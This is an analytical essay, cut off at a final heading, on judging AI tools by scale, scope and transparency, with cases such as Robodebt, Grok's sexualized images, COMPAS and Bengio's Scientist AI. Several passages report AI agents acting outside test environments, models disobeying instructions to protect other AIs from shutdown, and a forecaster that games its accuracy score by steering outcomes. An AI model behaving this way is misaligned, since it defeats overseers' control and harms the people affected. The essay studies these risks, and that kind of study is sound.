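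A tool that reaches more people doesn't always treat them more uniformly. A chatbot can have hundreds of millions of users and give each of them a different answer. A tenant-screening program that every landlord in one small town uses reaches few people, but it can leave one of them with nowhere to live.

In *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O'Neil names three marks of a harmful model: opacity, scale and damage. A model is opaque if the people it scores can't see how it works or don't know it exists, and it does damage if it works against their interests. O'Neil writes that scale turns such models "from local nuisances into tsunami forces". None of the three marks depends on the model's technique, and even a formula in a spreadsheet can have them all.

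One of O'Neil's cases is Kyle Behm, a student who had taken time off from college for treatment of bipolar disorder. He applied for a low-paid job at a supermarket, and a personality test ruled him out. He then applied to other large chains, but they used similar tests and none of them hired him. The test would have been only an annoyance if a single employer had used it.

### Ten employers and one hiring tool

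Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same tool and it always treats an application the same way, the chance is one in ten.

The table compares what happens, on average, to 1,000 good applicants who each apply to all ten employers.

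| | Independent errors | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Applicants with no wrongful rejection | 349 | 900 |
| Applicants whom all ten reject | almost certainly 0 | 100 |

Both arrangements produce the same number of mistakes, and the shared tool's mistakes affect fewer people. But most people need only one job. An applicant with three unfair rejections still has seven offers, while the 100 people the shared tool rejects have none.

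The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman explain why this matters morally. They call a decision arbitrary if it doesn't serve the decision-maker's own aims. For example, an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces will probably end up with worse staff. Creel and Hellman argue that this alone doesn't wrong the rejected applicants, because nobody owes strangers a duty to run a business efficiently. Rejecting people for their race does wrong them, but not because it is arbitrary. When a whole sector uses one tool that shuts the same people out of work or credit, the harm is serious enough to need a justification, and an arbitrary tool has none. A tool that picks good employees has some justification, though Creel and Hellman doubt that it is always enough.

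It is less clear who commits the wrong. Each employer has only bought a popular product and may not know what its competitors use. The vendor seems the most likely candidate, since it knows how many employers have bought the tool.

The example also makes human employers look better than they are, because their errors are far from independent. Suppose that all ten distrust anyone with a long gap in their work history, and that this accounts for half of their mistakes. Then 5% of good applicants get no offers even without any software, and the shared tool doubles that number rather than multiplying it by a billion. That is still a large increase, but its size depends on how much employers already agreed, which few people have measured.

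Creel and Hellman propose spreading the errors around instead of trying to find them all. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If ten such models each reject a different tenth of the good applicants, and software picks one at random for every application, each employer makes as many mistakes as before. But the chance that all ten employers reject the same good applicant drops back to one in ten billion. Buying from different vendors may help less than it seems to, because models trained on the same data can make the same errors.

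The one advantage of uniformity is that a single correction reaches everyone. A vendor can fix a hiring tool overnight, but nobody can correct the judgment of a thousand managers that quickly. Someone still has to notice the error and want to fix it, which took years in the two largest public cases.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past childcare allowance applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest-scoring claims. In Pew's survey, 70% of Americans accepted the use of AI to find fraud in benefits claims. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no explanation of why a score was high. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the model's use of Dutch or non-Dutch citizenship as a risk indicator was unlawful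 and discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million the next year.

Families were ruined mostly by what the tax authority did after the check. It read the law as all-or-nothing, so a parent who couldn't prove that they had paid a small part of the cost had to pay back the whole year's allowance. Some parents owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called its December 2020 report *Unprecedented Injustice* and blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government, which had promised each wronged parent at least €30,000, resigned a month later. By 2025 nearly 70,000 people had applied for redress, and officials had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims.

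It is hard to say how much of this the model caused. Many parents came under suspicion, regardless of their own scores, because officials were investigating their childcare agency. Even an accurate model would have sent people into a system that demanded a year's money back over a missing receipt. Lawyers and officials had written that all-or-nothing rule themselves, and it applied as uniformly as any software.

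### Robodebt and simple division

Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage without any machine learning. The government pays some benefits every two weeks and reduces them when a person earns more. To look for overpayments, the scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as the person's earnings for each two-week period.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of the first 13 two-week periods of the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the other 13. The yearly income is A$13,000, which averages A$500 per period. Under the scheme, the student would appear to have earned A$500 every two weeks while claiming to earn nothing. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned, that creates a debt of A$250 × 13 = A$3,250 for someone who reported their income honestly. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady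 incomes, which people who move on and off benefits seldom have.

Government staff had used averaging before, usually along with other evidence. The scheme removed most of the human checking and left people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. The formula was no worse than before, but nobody was looking at the cases it obviously didn't fit.

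The government conceded in a 2019 court case that such a debt was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia approved a settlement that included A$112 million in compensation. According to the judgment, the government had claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Split equally among those who paid, the compensation comes to less than A$300 each, on top of refunds. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

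Robodebt is a problem for sorting tools by technique. It relied on division by 26, which few people would call generative or analytical AI, yet it reached perhaps ten times as many people as the Dutch scheme and failed them in much the same way.

### Grok and the photographs on X

Software for making fake sexual images of real people was already common when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing them on the social network X. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images that Grok posted on X in the nine days before December 31, 2025. That day Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, 14 times as many.

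Researchers disagree about how many of them were sexual, mainly because they used different definitions.

- Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about three million, but it included men and children and counted swimwear.
- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of the images in its sample showed people in minimal clothing.

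These methods classify what a picture shows, so they can't determine how many of the people in it had consented. The Center also found 101 sexualized images of children in a sample of 20,000 and estimated from this that there were about 23,000 in total. Sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 18,000 to 28,000.

Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for this kind of material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. By the more conservative estimate, Grok posted that many sexualized images about every five hours. The comparison is rough because a pornographic video is usually worse than a picture of someone in a bikini, but no earlier tool had come close to Grok's output.

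Putting the ability on X changed who could use it and who saw the results. A user of an older tool had to find it, often pay for it, upload a photograph, and share the result somewhere else. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that a stranger on X could do all of this in one place, starting with an ordinary photo from somebody's post. Grok also published the altered picture, so the woman in it and her followers might see it within minutes. Some of the increase came from the launch of the image-editing feature itself in late December, rather than from publicity or the platform.

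X's restrictions on Grok in January are better evidence. On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. A week later, X also blocked requests to that account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused requests for bikinis but still produced leotards, and that people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. The harm rose and fell with access to a technique that stayed the same.

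X's safety work was tiny compared with its reach. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and an estimate of 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. That is about one safety worker for every 28 to 42 million users.

Regulators in several countries have acted, although mostly without final results:

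- **Canada.** The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found in June 2026 that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without appropriate safeguards. xAI accepted only some of the recommendations, as BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reported. The commissioner can't fine companies or order them to comply, and asked for both powers in a news release about the case.
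- **United Kingdom.** The communications regulator opened an investigation in January and still had no finding in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
- **United States.** Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports their claim that Grok had deliberately weak safeguards in order to attract users. The courts have not yet ruled.
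- **European Union.** A ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The European Commission is also investigating X under an older law, the Digital Services Act.

The new European ban is based on purpose, so it applies to a website with a hundred customers as well as to X. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, places extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess the risks of their own services, including the systems built into them. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, and that X had classed the spread of child abuse images as "low risk". Targeting the largest platforms picks out the right companies, but achieves little if those companies decide what to leave out of their own assessments.

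### Energy per use and energy in total

Energy use is probably the most common reason people give for thinking generative AI is worse than analytical AI. The best-known measurements come from *Power Hungry Processing*, which Sasha Luccioni, Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell first released in 2023. They measured the electricity that 88 models used on ten tasks.

| Task | Average energy for 1,000 uses |
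|---|---|
| Sorting text into categories | 0.002 kWh |
| Sorting images into categories | 0.007 kWh |
| Finding objects in images | 0.038 kWh |
| Writing text | 0.047 kWh |
| Generating images | 2.9 kWh |

Generating an image used more than 1,400 times as much energy as classifying a text, an often-cited gap. But finding objects in images, an analytical task, used nearly as much energy as writing text. Generating an image used about 60 times as much as writing text, although both are generative. Much of the difference in these figures comes from working with images rather than text.

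The measurements are now mainly of historical interest because the models were small by later standards. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini chatbot used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines, 33 times less than a year earlier. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 watt-hours as the average for ChatGPT. Both companies have an interest in reporting low numbers, but independent estimates from that year were similar.

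A typical prompt is no longer a good guide to how much energy heavy users consume, though. Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov reported in December 2025 that models used about 30 times as much energy, on average, when they reasoned at length before answering. The New Republic's *Does Generative AI “Work”?*, an opinion piece, cites a software engineer's estimate that a day of using the coding tool Claude Code took slightly less electricity than running a household fridge for a day. A fridge uses very roughly one kilowatt-hour a day, about as much as 4,000 of Google's median prompts. The estimate covers only one person's own use, but it makes the companies' per-prompt averages much less reassuring.

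The same article estimates that doing a simple sum with a chatbot takes several million times as much energy as using a calculator. That may well be right, and a chatbot is a poor choice for simple sums. But a calculator uses so little energy that several million times as much can still be a fraction of a watt-hour. Whether that matters depends on how many people use chatbots this way.

Total energy is the energy per use multiplied by the number of uses, so a tool that uses little energy each time can still use a lot overall. Researchers at Facebook wrote in 2022 that the company's data centers made trillions of predictions a day. If each prediction used only as much energy as sorting a text did in the 2023 measurements, one trillion would use two million kilowatt-hours, about as much as eight billion of Google's median prompts. The true energy per prediction could be quite different, but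 people who object to AI because of its energy use shouldn't assume that analytical tools use a negligible amount.

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers used about 415 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected that this would more than double by 2030. The total includes everything from email to video streaming. AI is the main reason for the expected growth, and generative AI probably accounts for most of AI's share, so someone who opposes a new gas plant for a data center has good reason to blame the demand for chatbots. But their objection is to the total amount of electricity used, and it would be just as strong if the data center ran only recommender systems.

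Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell also compared different models doing the same job, which is the fair way to test whether the technique itself wastes energy. To label 1,000 reviews as positive or negative, a small model built for that task produced 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide, while two general-purpose generative models produced 2.66 and 4.67 grams, or 8 and 15 times as much. They found that general-purpose models used more energy even when the models were the same size, so technique explains part of the gap.

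An email company that sorts ten billion messages a day should not use a chatbot to do it. A small model that used 0.002 watt-hours per message would need 20,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and a chatbot that used 15 times as much would need 300,000. A person who asks a chatbot to sort 30 emails once wastes just as much energy per email, but the total would barely affect their electricity bill.

A generative tool can also use less energy than the alternative. Google DeepMind reported that GenCast, its generative weather model, produces a fifteen-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. Competing physics-based forecasts take hours on a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors. Training GenCast also took energy, but that energy can be spread over every forecast made with it. In this case, a rule against generative AI to save energy would favor the option that uses more.

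### When reach is a good thing

One objection to judging tools by scale is that scale multiplies benefits as well as harms. If AI-supported breast screening finds more cancers, it's better for ten million women to have it than ten thousand. A good hurricane forecast is wasted if only one town receives it. Vaccines are also widely used, so distrusting every widely used tool would mean distrusting them too.

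The objection is right about the simplest cases, in which

total effect = number of people × average effect on each person

Scale affects only the size of a tool's total effect. Whether that total is good or bad depends on the average effect, which depends on things like what decision follows from the output and whether anyone can correct a mistake. A large reach is only a reason to examine a tool sooner, as with the high-exposure tools in the invented example of 200.

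But a tool's average effect can change as it spreads, even from good to harmful. The hiring tool treats each applicant the same way whether one employer uses it or ten, but a rejection does far more damage when ten use it. O'Neil gives a similar example, college rankings. A magazine's formula for comparing colleges was fairly harmless while few people cared about it, but once it became a national standard, colleges spent money on whatever raised their position.

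Small trials are therefore useful but not sufficient. Suppose a new benefits system wrongly creates a debt for one person in 100. A trial with 10,000 people would produce about 100 false debts, enough for an agency to find the fault before extending the system to a million people and wrongly charging 10,000 of them. But a small trial can't show what happens when every employer in a sector buys the same software, because the others haven't bought it yet. Regulators would need to know who was using the tool and keep checking it as it spread.

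## Scope: how much a tool can do, and how freely it acts

A regulator monitoring a hiring tool as its use spreads at least knows what to check, because the tool does one job. A chatbot that drafts contracts, writes software and answers questions about a rash is much harder to check. If it can also send emails and spend money, the regulator may not hear of a mistake until after the money has been spent.

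Scope has two parts. Breadth is the range of tasks a tool can do, and autonomy is how much it can do in the world before a person has to approve. The best-known AI agents, systems that carry out tasks step by step using other software, have plenty of both, but a tool can have either without the other.

| | Informs people | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | tumor detector, GenCast | high-speed trading program |
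| Broad | chatbot with no access to other software | agent that browses the web and runs code |

Generative and analytical tools appear in both columns, and generative tools appear in both rows. GenCast is a generative model that only forecasts weather, and an undressing app is also a narrow generative tool. A trading program may need only a price forecast and a rule for when to buy, but it can ruin its owner within hours. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in under an hour.

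### Testing a tool with no list of uses

If a tumor detector makes no serious errors on 1,000 randomly chosen scans with known diagnoses, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the detector's serious error rate is below 0.3%. A detector with that rate would make no serious errors on 1,000 scans only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This reasoning works only if next year's scans resemble the ones in the test, which is a fair assumption for most hospitals. Nobody can draw a random sample of what people will ask a general-purpose model next year, because many of those uses don't exist yet.

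*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily testers can miss a possible use of a model. The researchers, at Anthropic, gave language models short descriptions of defendants from Florida and asked whether each defendant would reoffend. They chose this task partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a commercial program built to score defendants.

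The model also had a similar racial bias. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants 1.9 times as often as white ones. The language model's ratio was 1.5 when the descriptions left out race and 2.2 when they included it, although it flagged a smaller share of both groups than COMPAS did. So a text generator had acquired most of the ability of a controversial analytical tool, along with its bias, and the generator's developers found out only because they thought to test it.

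Tests on a small model may also fail to predict what a larger one can do. Ganguli and colleagues cite results for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, on adding three-digit numbers. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model with 175 billion got 80%. The difficulty is greater in 2026, because newer models can do far more things that somebody would have to think of testing.

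A hospital that wants a general-purpose model for one task can test it on that task, as Microsoft did with MAI-DxO. This is sensible if the model stays within the task. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players soon found that they could get it to discuss anything, because the game still ran on a broad model and the fantasy theme did little to restrict its use.

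### Tools that advise and agents that act

People who work on AI safety, or preventing serious harm from AI systems, seldom divide AI into generative and analytical. They argue about systems that only predict or advise versus systems that act.

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) made an early and influential case for the advisers. Karnofsky helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell and was explaining why it didn't recommend the Singularity Institute. The institute feared that a superhuman AI with a slightly wrong goal would wipe out humanity, and wanted to work out how to specify a safe goal. Karnofsky thought that even the best team would probably get this wrong, and that building advisers was safer.

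Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. In his account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would score best on some measure, such as journey length. The tool then displays the answer and the reasons for it, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can leave out the action if they can separate it from the calculation.

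Karnofsky based this view on the software of the time, and knew of no application that couldn't run as a tool. Even Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have listed its candidate answers with a score for each. An approach to advanced AI that made it impossible to separate calculating from acting would be evidence against this view. Karnofsky allowed that such approaches might exist, but thought most of them would also defeat the institute's plan.

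The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that even if people can build such tools, they won't stick with them, partly for economic reasons. If a person's approval takes up half the time in a process, then infinitely fast software can only double its speed, and a competitor who removes the person can go faster still. The person may also stop adding much. In chess played with computer help, humans at first contributed a great deal, but by around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

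The other part of the argument is about intelligence. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can simply report an answer. It can also choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and when to stop. So with enough training, the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, even at answering questions. One of Gwern's examples is YouTube's recommender, which moved from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. This made it more like an agent, though it still didn't generate any content.

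This argument predicts what people will build and buy, so it can be checked against the market. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a 2023 forum discussion, gave Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing the chatbots of the time, which were remarkably broad and did little except answer. But it judged that Gwern's prediction was proving more accurate, because developers were turning those chatbots into agents as fast as they could. A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay in 2012 had described the same progression on a small scale. The administrator would first write a program that answered a question, then let it act with as little human input as possible once its answers were reliable.

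In 2026, AI agents acted outside their test environments, as the evaluation group METR reported in August and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio discussed in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* Equally capable models that could only return text to a person would have had no direct way to do this. That supports Karnofsky's point about safety, although Gwern was closer to right about the market.

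A person who carries out the action is a weak safeguard if they hardly look at the tool's advice. As the Israeli officers described it, Lavender was a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because it scored people and an officer approved the strikes. They said the officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an AI system less dangerous. Developers can restrict what it knows, what it can do or how far ahead it can plan, or have another AI check its actions. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" with very broad knowledge and no goals of its own. It would explain and predict the world, and could check the actions of other companies' agents.

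*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a predictor that takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. In everyday terms it would be analytical, because its output is a number, but people could ask it about almost anything.

Ordinary language models learn to continue human text, including text by people who are lying or who want something. The predictor's training data would instead label most text as a person's claim. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the system would have to estimate the probability that the Earth is flat, and could conclude that a group of people share a false belief. The training would also never reward the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance, and they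 hope it leaves the predictor with no reason to try to influence events.

The central result of the 2026 paper is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how well they do on the training objective, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute the real ones directly.

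They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor checks a mental health chatbot, and gravely harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgments for each of them. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That caution is necessary because a single model's errors tend to occur together, as with the hiring tool that rejected the same applicants everywhere. A predictor with one mistaken belief, such as that flattery never hurts a distressed person, could get all 10,000 judgments wrong.

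Bengio and colleagues say researchers could test their claim that R is small by training many predictors from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar training scores. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it. Their argument covers only hidden goals in the predictor itself, not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or any agent built on top of it.

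In late 2026 Scientist AI was still mainly a research program. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* describes it as a system that researchers are building, and reports that in June 2025 Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers. The July paper gives requirements for marking the training data but no finished method, and leaves most of the experimental testing to future work. Introducing an interview with Bengio, Wiblin (2026) notes that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as on paper and fear it will arrive too late to matter. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the system would run into the same failures as agents.

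Bengio's own plans have moved toward agents. In that interview, for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that there is demand for agents with goals, and that an agentic Scientist AI is the next step after the checker. A simple version would be easy to make. A program could list possible actions, use the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely, and carry out the best. This is Karnofsky's first step followed by the agent's second step. Bengio thinks the same mathematics can provide safety guarantees for such an agent, but LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic versions as current research, which the published safety case doesn't cover.

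Gwern's argument therefore seems to have persuaded the market and, in part, one of the best-known advocates of non-agentic AI. It also implies that a model's design alone doesn't determine how autonomous a product is, because a few lines of ordinary code around the model can turn an adviser into an agent.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A system that only predicts can still change the world if people act on its predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, it may charge a high interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a harmless tool, also makes performative predictions, because drivers who follow its directions change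 the traffic it predicts.

Suppose that when a bank's software forecasts a default rate of *p* for a group of borrowers, the share who actually default is

0.2 + 0.5*p*

20% of borrowers would default if no forecast raised their interest rates. The bank starts with 20% as its forecast, sees that it was too low, and then uses each year's actual default rate as the next year's forecast.

| Year | Forecast | Share who default |
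|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 35% |
| 3 | 35% | 37.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 38.75% |

The gap between the forecast and 40% halves each year. At 40% the forecast comes true exactly, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. Perdomo and colleagues call this performative stability. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a point if outcomes don't react too strongly to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the 0.5 were 1.5, the forecasts would go from 20% to 50% to 95%, and then everyone would default.

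An auditor who compared the stable forecast with the results would find it perfectly accurate, even though the forecast doubled the number of defaults. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that, much more generally, a predictor can shape outcomes while its predictions remain practically indistinguishable from the truth. A stable model can also be a poor one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining settles on the model with the largest error.

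A reward for accuracy can make matters worse. Take a riskier group, whose default rate is 0.4 + 0.5*p*. The forecast that comes true is 80%. Counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0, its average squared error is

0.8 × (1 − 0.8)² + 0.2 × (0 − 0.8)² = 0.16

If the software instead forecasts a 100% chance of default, 90% of people default and the average squared error falls to 0.10. The second forecast is false and ruins more people, but it gets a better score because it makes the outcome more predictable. If developers trained the software on the results of its own forecasts, the training would push it toward 100%, even though nobody had given it a goal of bankrupting anyone.

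Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this kind of steering. Under Bengio's design, each training round uses a fixed dataset, so the predictor can't improve its score by making the world easier to predict. But an honest forecast of 40% would still double the defaults in the first group. Bengio's 2025 proposal suggests asking what would happen if the system had no influence, which gives 20% here. That answer is honest, but it would be too low once the bank acted on it.

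Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if published. If depositors trust a forecaster, either "this bank will probably survive" or "this bank will probably collapse" could prove accurate. The 2026 paper would leave the choice to separate code with explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. This seems right, since accuracy can't determine which forecast to publish.

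How much a forecast affects the outcome it predicts depends on what people do with it. A hurricane forecast leads people to evacuate but doesn't affect the hurricane. A loan score, which comes from an equally analytical tool, can help cause the default it predicts.

### Generative training as a warning sign

Most of the broadest and most autonomous systems of 2026 grew out of generative training. A model that learns to continue all kinds of text also learns something about medicine, law and programming, and developers can then connect it to other software. So "generative" is a fair warning sign at the frontier. Someone who knows only that a leading company has built a powerful new generative model has good reason to worry more than if the company had built a tumor detector.

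Bengio's deeper reason for the worry is that he thinks models trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, including self-preservation. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points to experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AIs from being shut down. He finds this behavior hard to explain by training for rewards but easy to explain by imitation of people. If he is right, technique would matter even among tools with the same breadth and autonomy, which would count against the premise that knowing a tool's technique adds little once people know its other features.

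The evidence for this explanation is still indirect, and Bengio also blames reinforcement learning, which can make a recommender more like an agent too. Even if imitation is the main cause, the problem would be imitating people, not generating content. GenCast learned to imitate the atmosphere, which has no drives to learn. Bengio's predictor would use similar neural networks to a chatbot's and learn from much the same text, but he expects it to be safer because of what its training rewards.

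The word "generative" is also a less useful warning the more people know about a product. A company that connects a model to its email and bank account knows what the model can access, and can require approval before each payment or disconnect the account. The company doesn't need the word to judge what the model can do or how freely it acts, although its customers might.

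## Transparency: who can check a tool

Customers have the most reason to fall back on the word "generative" when a company keeps everything else about its product secret. The usual remedy is transparency, but people use that word for four different things:

1. People know that someone is using a tool on them.
2. Outsiders can see what data the developers used and how well the tool did in tests.
3. A person can follow how the tool got from an input to an output.
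4. Someone harmed by an output has the information and the opportunity to contest it.

A tool can be transparent in one way but not in others. Users may learn from a chatbot's opening message that it is AI, but nothing about how it was trained or tested. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, publish its training data, but nobody can trace by hand how its billions of adjustable numbers produce a sentence. Anyone can follow Robodebt's division by 26, but the government's early letters didn't clearly explain the averaging, so people had little information to use when they contested a debt. A Medicare patient can use medical notes to appeal a decision based on nH Predict without knowing how the software works.

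### A trade secret in a Wisconsin court

COMPAS, the commercial program that scores defendants, is an analytical tool with a secret method. In 2013 prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. The pre-sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated Loomis a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison, followed by five years of supervision.

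Loomis appealed, partly because Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated its weighting of the answers as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the scores, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court required future reports to warn judges that the weighting is secret and that studies had questioned whether COMPAS overrates the risk of minority defendants. In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson noted that the court had asked lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers.

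Checking a tool's inputs is of limited use when you can't tell how much each one affects the result. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler describes such a case in *Code of Silence* (2017). A parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner, after he received a high COMPAS score. He found that one answer on the form was wrong but couldn't show how much it had raised the score.

Outsiders could still test COMPAS as a whole despite the secrecy. For ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and compared them with later criminal records. They found the racial gap in wrongly flagged defendants without seeing the formula. Such tests can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but a person contesting a single score needs to know what produced it.

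The European Union's top court gave less weight to trade secrets in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used her data, and that a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

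### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using models that people can follow, so that courts don't have to settle for explanations of secret or unreadable ones.

The usual alternative is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the unreadable one and present it as an explanation. Rudin points out that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, in one case in ten it explains a decision that the original didn't make. Even when the two agree, they may have reached the same answer in different ways.

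People often assume that readable models are less accurate. Rudin replies that when the data is a table of meaningful facts, such as age and criminal record, there is often little or no difference. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
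- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Florida data, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin proposes that nobody should use an unreadable model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs as well.

The rules flag every 19-year-old man in the data, including those with no prior offenses, and many people would object that it is unfair to jail someone for being young and male. But those people can see the rule they object to, and a defense lawyer could make the same objection in court.

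The main reply is that knowing whether a tool works can matter more than knowing how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has long relied on treatments that doctors don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. On this view, a hospital should ask whether someone has carefully tested a diagnostic tool on patients like its own. Readable models also have more trouble matching opaque ones on images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. However, Rudin and others have built image models that explain a label by showing similar parts of known examples.

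London's reply is convincing for breast screening, where researchers could count the cancers that each method found and missed in a trial with more than 100,000 women. It is much weaker for bail, where nobody can check the score of a defendant who stays in jail. Rudin's argument is strongest for decisions like bail, because the data is usually a table and the person being scored has a right to answer.

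People who can read a model may still miss its mistakes, though. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing when it was badly wrong, possibly because the extra numbers distracted them.

### Thirteen companies and 100 questions

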